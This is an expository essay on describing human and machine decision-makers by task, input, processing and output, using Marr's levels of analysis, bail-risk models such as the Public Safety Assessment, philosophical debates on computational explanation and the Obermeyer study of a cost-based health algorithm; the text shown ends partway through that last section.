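# Describing human and machine decision-makers by task, input, processing and output: what such computational-level explanations show and what they leave out

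## What does it mean to describe a decision-maker by task, input, processing and output?

One way to describe a human or machine decision-maker is to state its task, the information it takes in, how it processes that information and what it puts out. Rastogi, Liu and colleagues (2022) proposed this four-part scheme in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* to compare people with machine-learning (ML) models, which are programs that derive a rule for prediction from past cases. They wanted to combine human and machine judgments, so they needed an inventory of how the two differ. The inventory takes its form from cognitive science, where the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that handles information. Rastogi and colleagues place their scheme at the most abstract of these, the computational level, which concerns what a system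 computes and why that is the right thing to compute. They call explanations of this kind "inherently reductive", and often useful for that reason.

### A judge and a risk model

American police make more than ten million arrests a year. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and the wait can last months. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used data on New York City arrests between 2008 and 2013 to build a statistical model for the same decision, and compared it with the judges who had heard the cases.

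The judge's task is to assess what the defendant would do if released, not to decide guilt or punishment. In most states, the judge considers two risks: that the defendant will fail to appear in court, and that the defendant will commit a new crime. New York law limited these judges to the first. Their input included the current charges, the prior criminal record, and the defendant's demeanour and clothes, which were usually those worn at the arrest. They also had a recommendation from a six-item checklist, which covered such things as having a phone, a local address and a full-time activity, so the decisions in this data come from a judge plus a checklist. The processing took place in the judge's head. The output was release, a sum of bail or detention without bail, which Kleinberg and colleagues simplified to release or not.

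The model's task is to predict failure to appear. Its inputs are the defendant's age, the current charge and the past record, including earlier failures to appear. Age is the only demographic input, and only the most serious charge is described in any detail. The model processes these inputs with gradient-boosted decision trees. These are a sequence of small flowcharts, each fitted to reduce the error left by the earlier ones, and their results add up to a single score. The output is a probability between 0 and 1. It becomes a decision only when somebody sets a cutoff and detains every defendant above it, and the model does not determine where that cutoff should be.

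The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which courts do use, is much simpler. It gives points for nine factors from a defendant's age, record and current case and converts the totals to scores, according to *How the PSA Works*, a guide from APPR, the organisation that supports the tool. The score for failure to appear runs from 1 to 6 and uses four factors: a pending charge, a prior conviction, a hearing missed in the past two years and one missed before that. According to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, the tool does not recommend release or detention. Each court system writes its own policy for matching scores to conditions of release, and the judge makes the final decision.

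### Marr's cash register

Marr, in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision* (1982), explained the three levels with a supermarket cash register. The computational level describes what the register does and why. The register adds, which means it maps pairs of numbers to single numbers, such as (3, 4) to 7. Marr's explanation for why it adds rather than, say, multiplies is that addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing costs nothing, and adding nothing to a purchase leaves its price unchanged. The total does not depend on the order in which goods reach the cashier, or on whether shoppers sort them into two piles and pay for each separately. Someone who buys an item and returns it for a refund has spent nothing.

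These rules almost define addition, though Marr took it as a theorem that they define it fully. A shop could obey all of them by cubing its prices, summing the cubes and charging the cube root of the result, which would make two one-dollar items sell for about $1.26. Excluding such a shop requires a further rule, such as that two of an item cost twice as much as one. So a purpose can narrow down the function a great deal and still fail to single it out if one expectation is left unstated.

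The algorithmic level describes how the register represents numbers and what procedure it uses to add them. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals, and a procedure that is easy in one notation can be very awkward in another. With Arabic numerals, the register can add the rightmost digits first and carry when the sum exceeds 9. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Gears or chips can carry digits, and a child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the register's transistors. Marr's other example was a tic-tac-toe-playing machine that two engineers built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set.

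The levels constrain one another only loosely, and Marr thought that many disputes about the brain came from explaining a phenomenon at the wrong level. For example, the afterimage of a light bulb should be explained by physical mechanisms, while an explanation of the Necker cube, a line drawing whose depth seems to flip as one looks at it, should mention the two solid shapes the drawing could depict.

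PSA scores, like the totals on a cash register, can be calculated by different physical means. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids staff to calculate the scores by hand and requires software instead, "to avoid human error". A clerk and a program using the same points table compute the same function by the same procedure, so the rule concerns only the physical means, one of which produces errors more often.

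*From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (Marr and Poggio, 1976) had four levels instead of three, with an extra one between the algorithm and the hardware. Poggio later recalled that an earlier version, from work on the visual system of the fly, had "behavior" at the top, and that Marr insisted on replacing it with computation. This matters because a complete record of a cash register's totals would describe its behaviour without explaining why those totals are right. Likewise, when we describe a decision-maker by task, input, processing and output, the input and output alone only record behaviour, and the task makes the description a computational one.

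### The notation

Rastogi and colleagues put the scheme into symbols. A case comes with features X. The agent perceives them as s(X), which need not equal X: a judge who skims a long criminal record may register "many convictions" where the file lists eleven. The agent brings past experience D, takes an action a from the set of available actions A, and an outcome O(X, a) follows, which depends on the case and on the action. A policy π assigns an action to each possible X. The objective F turns a whole policy into one number, for example the average outcome to which it leads. Only some policies are feasible for a given agent, and these form the set Π. The agent searches that set by some procedure OPT and settles on a policy π̄. If the search were perfect, π̄ would be the policy in Π with the highest F:

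π̄ ∈ arg max F(π), for π in Π

Each symbol has a subscript, H for the human or M for the machine, and an inequality such as Fₕ ≠ Fₘ shows a difference between the two.

For the bail model one can fill in nearly every symbol. Kleinberg and colleagues trained it to keep a particular penalty low. Write m(X) for the predicted probability and y for what happened, with y = 1 if the defendant failed to appear and y = 0 otherwise. The penalty for one case is

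−[y log m(X) + (1 − y) log(1 − m(X))]

When a defendant fails to appear, the penalty (with natural logarithms) is about 0.11 if the model had put the risk at 0.9 and 2.30 if it had put the risk at 0.1. The objective Fₘ is to keep the average penalty low, so it favors accurate probabilities but has no term for the harm of a month in jail. Strictly, Fₘ evaluates predictions, although F in the notation is meant to evaluate policies. Rastogi and colleagues remove this distinction by using "prediction" and "decision" interchangeably. In a courtroom, however, somebody has to choose the cutoff that turns a predicted risk into a decision.

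The experience Dₘ is a training set of 443,751 cases. Outcomes to learn from exist only for the 73.6 percent of defendants in the data whom judges released, since a defendant in jail cannot skip court. The feasible set Πₘ contains every function that a sum of trees can express. For OPTₘ, the researchers divided the training data into five parts, fitted trees of varying depth and number on four, and kept the settings that gave the smallest error on the fifth.

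For the judge, most of the same symbols stand for unknowns. Fₕ may include racial equity, or a special concern about violent crime, whatever the law says about flight risk. Dₕ is the judge's experience from a career of hearings and from life outside court. Nobody can write down Πₕ or OPTₕ. Only Aₕ is easy to fill in, because the law sets it out. Under the federal bail statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2011), a judge can release a defendant on a promise to appear, release with conditions, order a short detention so that another authority can step in, or detain until trial. There are more than a dozen possible conditions, including a curfew, medical treatment and the custody of a named person, and the judge must pick the least restrictive combination that is sufficient. The model's output has no counterpart to these options or to that requirement.

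Outcomes can also differ between the judge and the PSA, even for the same defendant. The federal judge has to consider danger to the community, while the PSA predicts new arrests, including arrests by summons. Arrest is a measurable but imperfect proxy for danger, because some crimes lead to no arrest and police sometimes arrest innocent people. In the notation, Oₕ(X, a) ≠ Oₘ(X, a).

### Twelve differences

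Rastogi and colleagues drew their list of twelve entries from earlier surveys in psychology, machine learning and the study of how people use computers.

| Part | Difference | Symbols | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Objective | Fₕ ≠ Fₘ | Several aims, some hard to encode | Usually average performance alone |
| Task | Construct of interest | Oₕ ≠ Oₘ | The thing itself, such as need for care | A proxy, such as cost of care |
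| Input | Available information | Xₕ ≠ Xₘ | Includes what nobody has coded as data | Coded features only |
| Input | Past experience | Dₕ ≠ Dₘ | A lifetime across many domains | Very many cases of one task, with fixed fields |
| Processing | Models of the world | Πₕ ≠ Πₘ | Causal; can learn from few examples | Mathematically tractable; need large samples |
| Processing | Perception of inputs | sₕ ≠ sₘ, πₕ ≠ πₘ | Misses small numerical differences; looks for causes | Registers small differences; relies on statistical patterns |
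| Processing | Choice among models | OPTₕ ≠ OPTₘ | Quick heuristics | Numerical optimisation, often costly |
| Output | Available actions | Aₕ ≠ Aₘ | Wider range, including gathering more facts | Narrower range |
| Output | Explanation | none | Makes sense to others; may not match the real process | Traceable steps; hard for people to follow |
| Output | Uncertainty | none | Tends to give a bare verdict; poor calibration | Can give a number; calibration varies |
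| Output | Consistency | none | May decide the same case differently | Same output for the same input |
| Output | Time | none | Slow, with little time to spare | Many decisions quickly |

Four of the five differences under output have no symbol, because π returns only one action for each X, not a reason, a degree of confidence or a duration. Rastogi and colleagues describe human inconsistency in words, but their formalism can't represent it as it stands, because π is a function and always returns the same action for the same X. To describe a judge who releases a defendant in the morning but would have jailed the same defendant in the afternoon, one has to include the hour among the features X or let π be random.

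Rastogi and colleagues wrote the machine column in 2022 and 2023 with supervised prediction models in mind, meaning models that people train on past cases with known outcomes. The column fits the bail model well, but it is a much poorer fit for language models, whose basic training is to predict the next piece of a text. A language model can write fluent explanations, which the table lists as a human strength. The row on consistency doesn't hold for language models either. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, gave varying probabilities when researchers asked it repeatedly about the same event. Rastogi and colleagues had excluded randomised models from their scope.

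The scheme also covers only decisions that rest on a prediction. Bail decisions do, at least as the law frames them. Sentencing depends partly on the chance of a further offence, but Kleinberg and colleagues point out that it also depends on deterrence, retribution and the offender's remorse, which no one had measured. One can still write down an X and an A for a sentencing judge, but a comparison based only on predicted reoffending would leave out most of what the judge was deciding.

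### Where the scheme departs from Marr

By Marr's definitions, much of this description is not at the computational level. Rastogi and colleagues write that explanations at that level often cover "the ways in which the agent *perceives and processes* these inputs", but Marr assigned procedures to the algorithmic level. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) follow Marr in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*. One of their examples, similar to the bail model, is a hospital tool that predicts when a patient will deteriorate. They place the goal of better outcomes through timely prediction at the computational level, and gradient-boosted trees, as one method among several, at the algorithmic level. Love (2015) takes a stricter view in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, where the computational level covers the relation between inputs and outputs, and how the system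 gets from one to the other is irrelevant. Researchers disagree about how much a computational-level account can explain, but on either reading "internal processing" does not belong in one.

The task belongs at the computational level, while input and output belong partly there and partly at the algorithmic level. Which facts about a defendant reach the judge is a computational matter. The form those facts take, whether eleven separate convictions or an impression of "many", is algorithmic, because Marr put the representation of input and output at that level. Perception s is algorithmic too. The row on time also involves the third level, because speed depends on hardware as well as on method.

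Π and OPT raise a further complication because internal processing covers both how a decision-maker learns a policy and how it applies that policy. For the bail model, OPT runs during training. Afterwards the trees stay fixed, and they score each new defendant without any search. OPT therefore explains how the model came to have its policy, while the trees explain how one defendant came to have a score of 0.3. Marr's three levels do not treat learning separately, and Hamrick and Mohamed note that Poggio later proposed adding it as a separate level. Learning and applying a policy are hard to separate in a judge, who can go on learning from one hearing to the next.

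The distinction between these parts matters because evidence for one does not carry over to the others. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected value. The agent might calculate and compare the expected values, follow a rule of thumb such as taking the best payoff on the likeliest outcome, or imagine a few outcomes and average them. If these methods lead to the same choices, we can't tell from a record of those choices which method the agent used. The PSA is a clearer example. A table of the final failure-to-appear scores for every combination of the four factors would give every defendant the same score as the points system does, without any adding.

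One can look up the bail judge's task in a statute, but the statute gives the task the judge ought to pursue, which may differ from the one the judge does pursue. The model's training objective is in its code. To identify the judge's inputs, one needs to know what was in the file and in the room, while the outputs are in the court's records. Describing the processing requires a different kind of evidence. Ku and colleagues list reaction times, patterns of error and judgments of similarity as the usual evidence about human procedures, and much the same evidence, without the reaction times, for language models. Marr also relied on errors, because different algorithms fail in different ways when pushed to their limits. He and Poggio had devised a procedure by which the brain might match the images from the two eyes, but experiments on human vision convinced them that the brain does not use it.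 They replaced the procedure and kept their computational theory unchanged.

Every step of the boosted trees' processing can be inspected, so nobody has to infer it. We have less evidence of the judge's processing. Federal law requires written reasons for a detention order, but Rastogi and colleagues, citing a classic review in psychology, warn that people's explanations of their decisions may not correspond to the processes that produced them.

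## Why describe the decision instead of the mechanism?

Researchers have little evidence of how a bail judge thinks, so it may be sensible to describe only the task, the inputs and the outputs. Marr had a stronger reason for starting with these. He thought we could have a complete account of a mechanism and still not know what it was for, and that we would not understand the mechanism without knowing that.

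### Feathers and aerodynamics

Marr came to this view after trying the opposite approach. In 1969 he published a theory of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that seems to help us learn motor skills. According to the theory, each of the cerebellum's 15 million Purkinje cells could learn more than 200 patterns. Even if the theory was correct, it disappointed him because it gave so little help to anyone who wanted to program a mechanical arm. A versatile arm would apparently need a large, simple memory, but the theory didn't explain why, or what the memory should contain.

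Marr concluded that nobody could explain perception from neurons alone, any more than one could explain how birds fly from their feathers alone. The structure of feathers and the shapes of wings make sense once we know some aerodynamics. He applied the same argument to cells in the retina, each of which responds to light in a small region called its receptive field. Light in some parts of the field excites the cell, and light in others inhibits it. A physiologist can learn how the cell comes to behave this way by tracing the wiring, but needs the mathematics of filters to explain why the field is circular and why its two zones are shaped as they are.

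*In Defense of the Approach*, a later chapter of *Vision* (Marr, 1982), describes networks of neurons that several theorists had proposed for matching the images from the two eyes. Almost all of these networks computed the wrong thing because nobody had first stated the problem precisely.

The comparison with flight works best when one can study the task apart from the creature that performs it. Air obeys the same laws around a wing and a kite. Poggio thought that vision was similar and that a theorist needed only general knowledge of the physical world, such as that two solid objects can't be in the same place. Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr’s Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, reply that discovering the task itself often takes experiments. Warren and Whang, for example, varied the size of doorways and showed that the light reaching a person's eyes carries information about whether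 that person can walk straight through or must turn sideways. Studies of the mechanism can also change the description of the task. After researchers found two pathways in the visual brain, they divided what had looked like one task into recognising objects and locating them. Later work suggested that the second pathway's task is to guide action.

It can also be hard to describe a system's parts at the computational level. Marr explained vision one stage at a time, starting with the retina. Cooper and Peebles, in *Beyond Single-Level Accounts*, doubt that reasoning or planning can be divided this way, because memory, attention and goal-setting all affect one another. We have to ask why the mind has a working memory at all before we can ask what working memory is for. And dividing the mind into such parts is already a claim about how it works, so it goes below the computational level.

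A theory of why defendants miss court would be to bail judges what aerodynamics is to birds. Researchers can study why defendants miss court without studying judges, so Marr's argument partly applies here. But a judge's task depends on what the court is trying to achieve, unlike the laws of aerodynamics, which are the same whatever a bird wants.

### One task, many mechanisms

Marr printed a formula beside a cross-section of the retina and the circuit diagram of a silicon chip that Graham Nudd had built at Hughes Research Laboratories. He believed that the chip computed the formula and that the retina did too, at least roughly. If so, describing the parts of either one would miss what they have in common.

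Some philosophers doubt that describing only the mechanism would miss much. Egan's *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms* sets out and tries to answer a dilemma posed by Lawrence Shapiro. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour remove corks in the same way, so they don't count as different mechanisms. Two mousetraps may work in entirely different ways, but then almost the only thing true of both is that they catch mice, which Shapiro called "numbingly dull". Colin Klein made a similar argument about brittle materials. Metallurgists know that tempering makes steel less brittle, but almost nothing they know about brittle steel applies to brittle glass.

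Egan answers that a calculator and a brain almost certainly add in different ways, but the statement that both add is still informative because we can use it to predict what each will do with an enormous range of inputs. We can do this even though facts about the calculator's circuits aren't true of the brain.

Describing the decision instead of the mechanism works well for systems that compute the same function, because the same generalisations hold for all of them. This is true of a clerk and a software program that both score a defendant on the Public Safety Assessment. A judge and a risk model both assess flight risk, but they don't compute the same function. Describing them at this level makes it possible to compare them, but it doesn't provide generalisations that hold for both.

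### A shared vocabulary

Rastogi and colleagues wanted to give researchers "a common language" for comparing human and machine decision-makers. They also had a practical objection to some earlier experiments, whose design ensured that the people could not know anything the model didn't. A researcher who has to write down the inputs Xₕ and Xₘ before starting will notice this flaw.

A language can be useful without telling us anything about the world. Friedman (1966) made this point about economic theory in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, an essay first published in 1953. Viewed purely as a language, he wrote, a theory is a set of tautologies that serves as a filing system, and we should judge it by whether its categories are clear and whether we know where each item goes. His example was "supply" and "demand". In the market for a consumer good, the forces that affect supply and those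 that affect demand form two lists with few items in common, so the headings simplify the problem. They don't simplify it in a speculative market, where a rumour of a higher tax on profits affects today's buyers and sellers of shares alike and could go under either heading.

By this test, the four-part scheme works well for the risk model, whose inputs, trees and scores are separate things in a computer, but less well for the judge. Rastogi and colleagues classify a failure to notice small differences as part of perception, s, and a bias as part of the policy, π. But when a judge releases a defendant with a long record, the ruling doesn't show whether the judge overlooked some of the convictions, which would be a matter of perception, or noticed them all and thought them too old to matter, which would be a matter of policy.

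### What a description can afford to leave out

Rastogi and colleagues also regard the omissions as useful. Friedman had made the stronger claim that a hypothesis is important if it explains much by little, so an important hypothesis has to ignore most of the circumstances and will be false as a description of them.

His physical example was the law of falling bodies. An object falling from rest in a vacuum covers a distance s = ½gt² in time t, where g is about 32 feet per second per second. The formula also works for a compact ball dropped from a roof, even though the air pressure there is about 15 pounds per square inch. It fails badly for a feather in the same air, and it also fails for a ball dropped from 30,000 feet, where the air is thinner. So the test of whether the air can be ignored is how well the formula predicts, not whether 15 is close to zero, and the hypothesis has to include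 a statement of where the formula works.

Friedman extended the argument to living things. The leaves on a tree grow as if each sought as much sunlight as possible, though leaves do not actually seek anything. An expert billiard player makes shots as if calculating the angles with mathematical formulas, and firms behave as if they calculated how to maximise their expected returns. The evidence for these hypotheses is that they predict well, and Friedman denied that the absence of any such calculation counted against them.

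His argument justifies leaving something out only after someone has found that the omission does little harm, and Rastogi and colleagues' scheme comes with no such finding. A judge's tiredness late in the day may matter as little as air does to a falling ball, or as much as it does to a feather. We can't learn which from the scheme alone, because it makes no prediction that could turn out wrong.

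Predictions can also fail to distinguish rival hypotheses. Cooper and Peebles describe an experiment in which volunteers diagnosed virtual patients, asking about one symptom at a time and learning from feedback. Three quite different kinds of model reproduced the main results once the researchers added suitable features, such as memory decay or a bias towards confirming a first guess. Response times might help tell such models apart, but a purely computational account does not predict response times.

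### Agents without insides

Philosophers and computer scientists have also argued for ignoring the mechanism. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. One can apply physics to its circuits, rely on its design and assume that it works as intended, or take what he called the intentional stance. This means treating the computer as a rational agent that wants to win and knows the rules, and asking what such an agent would do. It is by far the easiest way to predict a strong player's move, but it fails when the computer blunders, and one then has to turn to the program or the circuits. Dennett equated the intentional stance with Marr's top level and, as Shagrir and Bechtel note, thought "computational" a misleading name for that level.

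Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described a similar level in *The Knowledge Level* (1982). At this level, an agent consists of goals, possible actions and a body of knowledge, and it follows a single law: if it knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. Newell acknowledged that this law often fails to determine behaviour. For example, a judge may know that either a curfew or jail would bring the defendant back to court. Newell's law permits both choices, so predicting the ruling requires more information, such as the statute's preference for the least restrictive condition.

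These positions differ in how much they claim about the agent. Friedman did not suppose that firms actually do the calculations. Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behavior by attributing them to it, whatever its internal workings.

Economists later disagreed about how far to take Friedman's position. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended it in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008) against colleagues who wanted to test economic models with brain scans. They argued that economic models make no assumptions about the brain, so the relevant evidence is what people choose, and evidence about the brain can't refute the models. On their view, saying that someone maximises a utility function is a consistent way to summarise that person's choices, whatever went on in their head.

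Nathan Berg and Gerd Gigerenzer criticised as-if models in *As-If Behavioral Economics* (2010), especially those of behavioural economics, a field that had promised a more realistic picture of how people decide. They objected that its models still describe people as weighing up every outcome and maximising a total, with extra parameters for things like a dislike of losses. Extra parameters make almost any model fit old data better, but a better fit doesn't show that the model will predict new choices, let alone that anyone decides that way. Berg and Gigerenzer wanted economists to study the process directly, by finding out what information people look for and when they stop looking.

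Gul and Pesendorfer's defence works for a model that claims only to organise choices, but such a model can fail when someone changes how people make those choices. Suppose a court starts showing judges a risk score before each hearing. Even an accurate summary of their earlier rulings may predict their next rulings poorly, because it contains nothing about how judges use advice. Someone who wants to predict the effect of the score therefore has a practical reason to care about how judges decide.

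### The retina's edge filter

Even if a description at this level is useful, it might still only state what needs explaining. Philosophers have argued about this mainly over Marr's account of the retina. The light-sensitive cells at the back of the eye register an image, which one can treat as a brightness I(x, y) at each point. Marr proposed that one group of cells further along signals

∇²G ∗ I

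The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, and G for a bell-shaped set of weights. Convolving an image with G replaces the brightness at each point with a weighted average of its surroundings, which blurs away fine speckle. The Laplacian, ∇², adds the second derivatives in the horizontal and vertical directions, so it measures how quickly the rate of change in brightness is changing.

A row of seven points with brightness 10, 10, 10, 30, 50, 50, 50 shows why this helps to find edges. This example leaves out the blurring and replaces the second derivative with the sum of a point's two neighbours minus twice the point's own value. For the five inner points, the results are 0, 20, 0, −20, 0. They change from positive to negative at the fourth point, in the middle of the step from dark to light. Marr called such a place a zero-crossing. A row that brightens evenly, such as 10, 12, 14, 16, gives only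 zeros and no crossing.

Marr wrote that, from a computational point of view, the formula is "a precise specification of what the retina does", as long as one adds a second group of cells that signals how the filtered image changes over time. He knew that the retina also converts light into nerve signals, copes with a huge range of brightness and has a specialised central region, all of which the formula leaves out. He said a physiologist would want to know how the retina computes the formula, and a receptor chemist would hardly admit that the formula had anything to do with the retina.

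Some philosophers deny that the retina computes the formula. In *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, Kirchhoff points out that the formula assumes smooth, noiseless light and a convolution over an infinite area, which no set of neurons can perform. Physicists use the ideal gas law without believing that real gas molecules exert no forces on one another, and Kirchhoff thinks we should likewise use the formula without believing that the retina computes it. Egan asks whether, by that standard, a pocket calculator adds. Its display is finite and it can overheat, but we don't usually conclude that it only seems to add. Kirchhoff replies that the argument about brains doesn't depend on what is true of calculators, but also grants that models of artificial systems are no less idealised. That makes it hard to see why the idealisations should count only against the claim that brains compute.

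### Statement, formula, sketch or reason

According to the most common reading of Marr, the computational level describes a task by what its inputs and outputs represent. For example, the visual system takes in light intensities and produces edges. On this reading, the level only identifies what needs explaining, and the explanation begins with the algorithm. Shagrir and Bechtel object that this would make Marr's theory trivial. Physiologists had recorded from brain cells that respond to oriented lines long before Marr wrote, so they already knew the task in this sense, but they had no theory of why the retina should filter an image one way rather than another.

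For Egan, the mathematics is central to the explanation. The filter would compute the same function even if its inputs had nothing to do with light. Calling its outputs "edges" is a gloss that connects the function to the ability we wanted to understand. The function is still explanatory, in Egan's view, because mathematicians understood functions of this kind before anyone applied them to the eye. If we recognise one in a mass of recordings, we can predict responses to untested images. In the general form of Egan's explanations, a system exercises an ability by computing a certain function in its normal environment.

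The new mechanists, a group of philosophers of science, think a full explanation must describe the mechanism as well as the function it computes. Piccinini and Craver, in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (2011), hold that an analysis of a mental ability is a sketch of a mechanism, which becomes a full explanation when someone fills in the missing structure. By this standard, Marr's formula is a start, but we still need to know which cells do the averaging and which do the subtracting. David Kaplan, whose version Egan discusses at length, proposed that a model explains something to the extent that its variables correspond to parts of the mechanism and the relations between the variables correspond to causes and effects.

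Egan's counterexample is the system that holds our eyes still. People can keep their gaze steady for 20 seconds or more in total darkness, so the brain must store the current position of the eyes. In Sebastian Seung's model, a network in the brainstem does this by adding up, or integrating, signals about eye velocity. The state of the whole network represents the position, and no smaller group of cells does. The position therefore matches no part of the network, and the model fails Kaplan's test, although it seems to explain a good deal. This counts heavily against a rule that every variable must match a part. Kaplan told Egan, however, that he requires only some of them to match. Egan also accepts that the network's behaviour depends on how its parts interact, and that the account is incomplete until someone has specified the algorithm and the hardware.

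Another objection is that a task can explain facts about the mechanism that performs it. Mechanists explain what a whole does by what its parts do, but Rusanen and Lappi, in *The Limits of Mechanistic Explanation in Neurocognitive Sciences*, point out that Marr sometimes went the other way. For example, two shapes fit the drawing of a Necker cube, which helps explain why some network in the brain has two stable states. *Revisiting the mechanism sketch argument* suggests that mechanists and their critics may really disagree about what tasks are. If a task exists independently of the mechanism that performs it, an analysis of the task can't be just an unfinished description of the mechanism.

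Shagrir and Bechtel take this independence seriously and stress the "why" in Marr's definition of the computational level, which they take to concern the environment. Their main example is the matching of images from the two eyes. If each eye sees four dots, there are 16 possible pairs, only four of which are correct. To find them, Marr and Poggio required that each dot match at most one dot in the other image and that depth vary smoothly almost everywhere. These rules work because an object is in one place at a time and most surfaces are smooth. Nothing in the two images themselves justifies the rules. In a world of spiky objects, a brain could follow the same rules and get the depths wrong.

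The same reasoning applies to the edge filter. The formula alone yields only zero-crossings, and Marr insisted that "we have no right to call these edges" without a reason. The reason is that brightness in our surroundings tends to change sharply where one object ends and another begins, where a surface turns, or where its colour or lighting changes. This explains why a system looking for objects would do well to compute second derivatives rather than, say, exponentials. We can also use it to predict when the filter will mislead. The edge of a shadow produces a zero-crossing even though no object ends there, and a white box against an equally bright white wall may produce none at the box's edges. We couldn't have learned either fact from the formula or from a complete wiring diagram of the retina.

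Shagrir and Bechtel criticise Egan for neglecting this half of Marr's theory, but their views are close. Egan also says that the filter helps an animal see in some environments but not others, and counts general facts about the environment as part of the computational level. They differ mainly over whether such facts supplement the mathematics or form half of the theory. Either way, the description explains why the system succeeds, but not how it produces its results. Piccinini and Craver are right to ask for the mechanism to explain how.

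### The judge on each reading

If the computational level only states a task, it shows what a bail judge is deciding, which is enough to distinguish the New York judge's job from the federal judge's. It doesn't explain why one defendant went home and another went to jail.

On Egan's reading, we would look for the function that maps each case to a ruling, which Rastogi and colleagues call π. With a good approximation of it, we could predict how the judge would treat a new defendant with two missed hearings and a steady job. But the approximation would lack much of what made the filter explanatory. The filter was standard mathematics before anyone found it in the eye, whereas a judge's policy probably matches nothing in a textbook. A statistical fit to a thousand rulings might predict the next one without making any of them easier to understand.

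Piccinini and Craver would ask how the judge gets from the file to the ruling, including whether the judge reads the checklist first and whether a bad impression of the defendant changes how serious the record looks. The answers would go under s and OPT in the scheme, but court records rarely contain them.

To answer Shagrir and Bechtel's "why", we would ask whether the judge's policy suits the defendants who come before that court. Suppose the judge detains people who have missed hearings, and this works because they tend to miss later ones. The court then starts sending text reminders, and most of the forgetful defendants turn up. The judge's policy is still the same function, but the reason for it is weaker. To describe this change, researchers need O(X, a), the way outcomes depend on the case and the ruling, which they can estimate from data on defendants. They also need F, which determines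 how many missed hearings would justify keeping one more person in jail, and they can't derive it from those data, however much they collect.

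## How is an agent's task fixed?

Court records don't contain F, so anyone who describes a judge has to find it elsewhere. One source is the judge's instructions. New York law, for example, told bail judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. Another is the process that produced the agent, such as the bail model's training. A third is what other people use the agent for. A court would use the bail model to help decide who waits in jail, although nobody trained it to make that decision. A fourth is the agent's behaviour. If a judge jails people charged with assault more often than people charged with theft who are just as likely to skip court, the judge appears to be trying to prevent violence, even if the law doesn't allow that aim.

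An agent's "task" can therefore mean the instructions it receives, what training or selection favoured, what people use it for, or what its behaviour seems to aim at. For a clerk who scores defendants on the PSA, all four are the same task, adding up points. For the judge they differ, and the choice among them determines which rulings count as mistakes. Jailing the assault defendant is an error if the task is the one in the statute, but may be a success if the task is to keep people safe.

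### What a loss function leaves out

A model's loss function, the penalty that training reduces, usually omits some of what a person cares about. In an example from Rastogi and colleagues, bankers consider the risk of default, but they may also care about keeping a client and about their own bank's lending practices. If a banker lends to a long-standing client whom a credit model ranks as a poor risk, the loan is a mistake by the model's objective. But the banker may have knowingly accepted the risk to keep the client, and the loan record alone doesn't show whether the banker accepted the risk or misjudged it.

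The bail model's penalty ignores the harm of jail and is the same whether a defendant who disappears was charged with shoplifting or murder. A judge may weigh both the harm of jail and the seriousness of the charge. Researchers have tried to infer some of judges' aims from their rulings.

The inequality Fₕ ≠ Fₘ covers such differences, but Fₕ and Fₘ are different kinds of task. Fₘ is the function people trained the model on, while Fₕ is what a person actually tries to achieve. If we compare their instructions instead, the New York judge and the bail model hardly differ.

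The border between the task and the processing is also less clear than the notation suggests. In one simulation, Rastogi and colleagues gave the human a different objective from the machine's by weighting some prediction errors more heavily than others. They took the weights from prospect theory, according to which people tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. But a person who overweights small probabilities may want accurate predictions and misjudge the odds, in which case the difference belongs under perception rather than the task. The distinction matters because showing people the correct odds could help those who misjudge them but not those who care more about rare events.

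### Cost of care and need for care

Even when everyone agrees on the aim, it may be impossible to observe directly. In *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), Jacobs and Wallach call such things "constructs", a term from the social sciences. We infer socioeconomic status, for example, from things we can observe, such as income. To do so we need a measurement model, which is a set of assumptions about how the construct relates to the data, and those assumptions may be wrong. The need for medical care is also a construct, and one widely used algorithm measured it badly.

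American health systems run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programs are expensive, so health systems use software to choose the patients. They apply such tools to about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these tools at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The algorithm calculated a risk score for each patient from a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the program and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

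At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. To measure the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer cutoff, replacing healthier White patients above it with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

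The cause was that the developers had trained the algorithm to predict the next year's total medical spending. It predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Possible reasons include poor transport, childcare and work commitments, discrimination by doctors, and distrust of the health system. Because less was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, an accurate prediction of cost was bound to understate Black patients' need.

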